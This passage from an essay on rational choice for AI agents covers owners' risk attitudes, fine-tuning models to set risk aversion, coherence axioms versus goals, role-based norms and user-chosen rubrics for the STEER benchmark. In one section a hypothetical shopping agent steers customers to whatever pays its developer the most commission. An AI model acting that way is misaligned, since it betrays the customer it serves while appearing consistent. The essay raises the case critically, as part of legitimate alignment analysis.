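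When an agent acts for someone else, that person's utility function is more relevant than the agent's. Suppose an owner has $10,000 and their utility is the square root of their wealth. Their agent can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $8,000. The gamble gains $1,000 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. The owner will then have either $20,000 or $2,000, which is as good to them as having $8,662 for certain, so accepting the gamble is as bad for them as losing about $1,340. If the same owner had $10 million, the risk would reduce the gamble's value to them by only about $2, and the agent should accept.

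The owner lives with the result, so the agent has good reason to adopt their attitude to risk, but not to copy everything they do. If the owner shows the certainty effect, an agent that copies them will violate mixture independence too. An owner who panics when markets fall may later wish the agent had not copied them. A human adviser deals with this by asking what the client would endorse on reflection, and an agent could do the same.

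If nobody specifies an attitude to risk, the model's default applies. Buchanan and Foster found that risk aversion differs between developers' models, so the choice of model can determine how risky an owner's portfolio is. An owner can also have a model trained to a particular attitude. Buchanan and Foster showed this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which closely matched the chosen values of β in the formula μ − β(σ² + μ²).

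The two targets, 0.0001 and 0.0045, represent quite different investors. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%, and another has 8% and 15%. If the formula uses percentage points for both return and standard deviation, an investor at 0.0001 values the portfolios at about 11.8 and 8.0 and picks the riskier one, while an investor at 0.0045 values them at about 4.2 and 6.7 and picks the safer one.

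This is good evidence that training can control a model's attitude to risk when it chooses a portfolio by outputting a single token. It is less clear whether the attitude would carry over to a negotiation or an insurance policy, especially since rewording the menus had a large effect on the same model before this training.

### Coherent agents with bad goals

Suppose a shopping agent always recommends whichever product pays its developer the highest commission. Its preferences are complete and transitive, adding an option never changes how it ranks the others, and no one could drain its money through a series of trades it would accept. The agent would pass every test of consistency even though it works against its customer.

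Supporters of the axioms accept this. Andrews proposes penalties for incoherence only to supplement other tests and training methods, and cites Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent but sometimes have unappealing goals. Coherence could even make matters worse, because an agent that pursues a bad goal consistently will probably get further with it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally to treating preferences as the basic material of rational choice. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. Suppose a customer always takes the train instead of flying. An agent could offer them a flight on a plane that runs on clean fuel if they avoid flying because of the climate, but not if they are afraid of flying. The customer's past choices fit both explanations, so the agent can't tell which is right from a utility function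 fitted to those choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that methods for training models on human preferences usually treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead judge an AI system by the norms of its role, as we judge an accountant or a nurse, and would have the people affected negotiate those norms. On this view, the commission-seeking agent fails because it betrays its customer, whatever its preferences are.

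The best reply is that most such roles include a duty not to waste the client's money, and an agent that loses $20 each time it circles back to the same choice fails in that duty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they suggest building systems whose preferences are coherent within a task, without a single utility function over everything. That is close to Andrews's proposal to test consistency within one role at a time. The reply doesn't support the stronger claim that an ideal agent would maximize one utility function across all its roles, but we don't need that claim to expect consistency from an agent that buys office supplies.

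### Letting users set the rubric

Raman and colleagues respond to these disagreements by letting users of STEER choose which elements, subjects and levels of difficulty to include and how to score them. Someone who thinks ambiguity aversion is reasonable, for example, can leave that element out.

The price is that two report cards may not be comparable, as an invented example shows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
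|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk aversion | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Avoiding the sunk cost fallacy | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average of both | 0.75 | 0.6 |

Model 1 wins if both elements count, but Model 2 wins if the user drops risk aversion. Raman and colleagues accept that their design provides no way to rank models "globally", and hope that groups with different needs will each settle on a ranking. Until then, a developer can look for the rubric that scores its model highest. Publishing the score for every element would make this easier to spot, and a buyer can protect itself by committing to a rubric before seeing any results.

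A rubric also can't express every reasonable standard. The owner with the square-root utility function, if we apply it to the prize alone, would take a certain $10,000 over a 50% chance of $25,000, but would gamble if the certain amount were below $6,250. A rubric that dropped the questions about risk wouldn't test for this, and one that rewarded every cautious answer would give full marks to a model that settled for $1,000. To test whether an agent suits this owner, someone has to write a new answer key from the owner's utility function. A program could calculate the answers, as STEER-ME's does, once the owner has worked out their utility function.
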